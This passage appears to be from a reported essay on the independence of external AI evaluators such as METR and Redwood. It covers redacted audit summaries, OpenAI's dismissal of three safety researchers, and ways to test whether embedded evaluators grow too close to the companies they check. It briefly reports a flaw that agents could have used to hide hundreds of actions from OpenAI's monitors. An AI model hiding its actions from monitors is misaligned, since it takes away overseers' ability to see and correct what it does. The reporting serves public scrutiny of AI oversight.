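METR and Redwood were similarly careful about OpenAI. Their summer exercise found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards. They passed this on but added that they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact the summary and not to disclose the redactions independently, so a reader cannot tell whether the summary is mild because the findings were mild or because OpenAI redacted it. The two nonprofits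 said they expected more openness next time.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

In early October, between the pledges and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took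 this to mean that it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It also said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. In its statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company doesn't say what information they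 mishandled or who received it.

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns, but it did not deny in that statement that contact with evaluators was involved. Both sides could agree that OpenAI objected to something the researchers told outsiders, and still disagree about whether the researchers were allowed to say it and whether it was the real reason. Nobody outside the company can settle that without the details.

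Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but all three researchers saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and thought the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to.

If Balesni accurately reported the reason OpenAI gave him, the company thought its own employees had got too close to the overseers, which is the reverse of the usual charge. A working relationship can change people on both sides. An OpenAI engineer who spends weeks with METR may come to think METR should see more than her managers want to show it.

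The dismissals could still make evaluators more deferential without changing anyone's loyalties. According to Wang, the message to remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". An employee who believes this will give an evaluator only the official answer. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out an evaluator's blind spots. An evaluator whose interviewees are frightened will know less and have to rely more on what the company's managers tell her.

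### How long would it take to show?

METR's November publications came three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team and rest mostly on earlier work. OpenAI signed its agreements only in mid-November. If identification develops as evaluators form friendships, pick up a company's habits and begin to say "we", a few weeks is too soon to expect much of it, and it would take even longer to appear in published reports, which take months to write. The absence of any known case of METR going soft on Anthropic is therefore very weak evidence that embedded evaluators stay independent.

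Some of the other effects could appear earlier. The change that Ellsberg described begins within weeks of getting access. Fear of losing access can begin on the first day, and may be strongest near the end of a short contract, when an evaluator is finishing her report and hoping for another contract. Transluce expects to do a larger assessment after its first six weeks, and METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of a second project. If Transluce's or METR's first report is mild, a researcher would have to rule out the wish to keep access before attributing that to friendship.

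METR could test this because it has staff inside Anthropic and staff who have never worked there. Before the embedded staff start examining an issue, both groups could write down how much they trust Anthropic's claims about it and answer the questions that researchers have used to measure how strongly auditors identify with a client. They could repeat this every few months. If the embedded staff's trust rose while their colleagues' stayed the same, METR would need to find out whether the embedded staff had learned something reassuring or had just grown fond of the company. The best way would be to give a few of the colleagues the same confidential files without having them work inside the company. Anthropic would have to agree to that, because under the present terms only six people from METR have employee-level access.
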